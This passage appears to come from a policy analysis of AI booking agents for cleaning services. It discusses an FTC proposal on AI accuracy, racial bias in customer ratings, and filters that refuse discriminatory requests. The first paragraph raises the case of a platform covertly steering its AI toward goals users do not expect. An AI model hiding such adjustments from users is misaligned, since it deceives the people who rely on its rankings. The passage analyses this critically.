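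A proposal the FTC published in July could affect booking agents more directly. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that secretly steering an AI system toward a goal its users don't expect could count as deception, even if the goal is to comply with anti-discrimination law. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, answered that correcting racial bias isn't deceptive and that civil rights law requires companies to remedy indirect discrimination. Whoever is right, a platform that adjusts its ratings shouldn't advertise "highest-rated cleaners first" without explaining the adjustment.

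### Adding a request filter

A constraint on selection rates can hide the discrimination that a request filter is meant to stop. Suppose half of a platform's equally available cleaners are Black, and 10% of customers ask for no Black cleaners. An agent that obeyed these requests could still give Black cleaners half of all bookings by sending them to 56% of the other customers (0.5 / 0.9), so an audit of total bookings would not detect the discrimination. Adding the filter stops the agent from carrying out those requests, and the constraint still limits disparities that nobody requested.

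Refused requests could also help correct the ratings. An average bias of 0.05 stars could mean that every customer takes 0.05 stars from Black cleaners, or that 5% of customers take a full star. If the bias comes from that 5%, and they also make openly racist requests, the platform could review the refused requests and stop counting those customers' ratings. This would remove the bias without adjusting any score by race. If every customer is slightly biased, dropping a few customers' ratings would change almost nothing.
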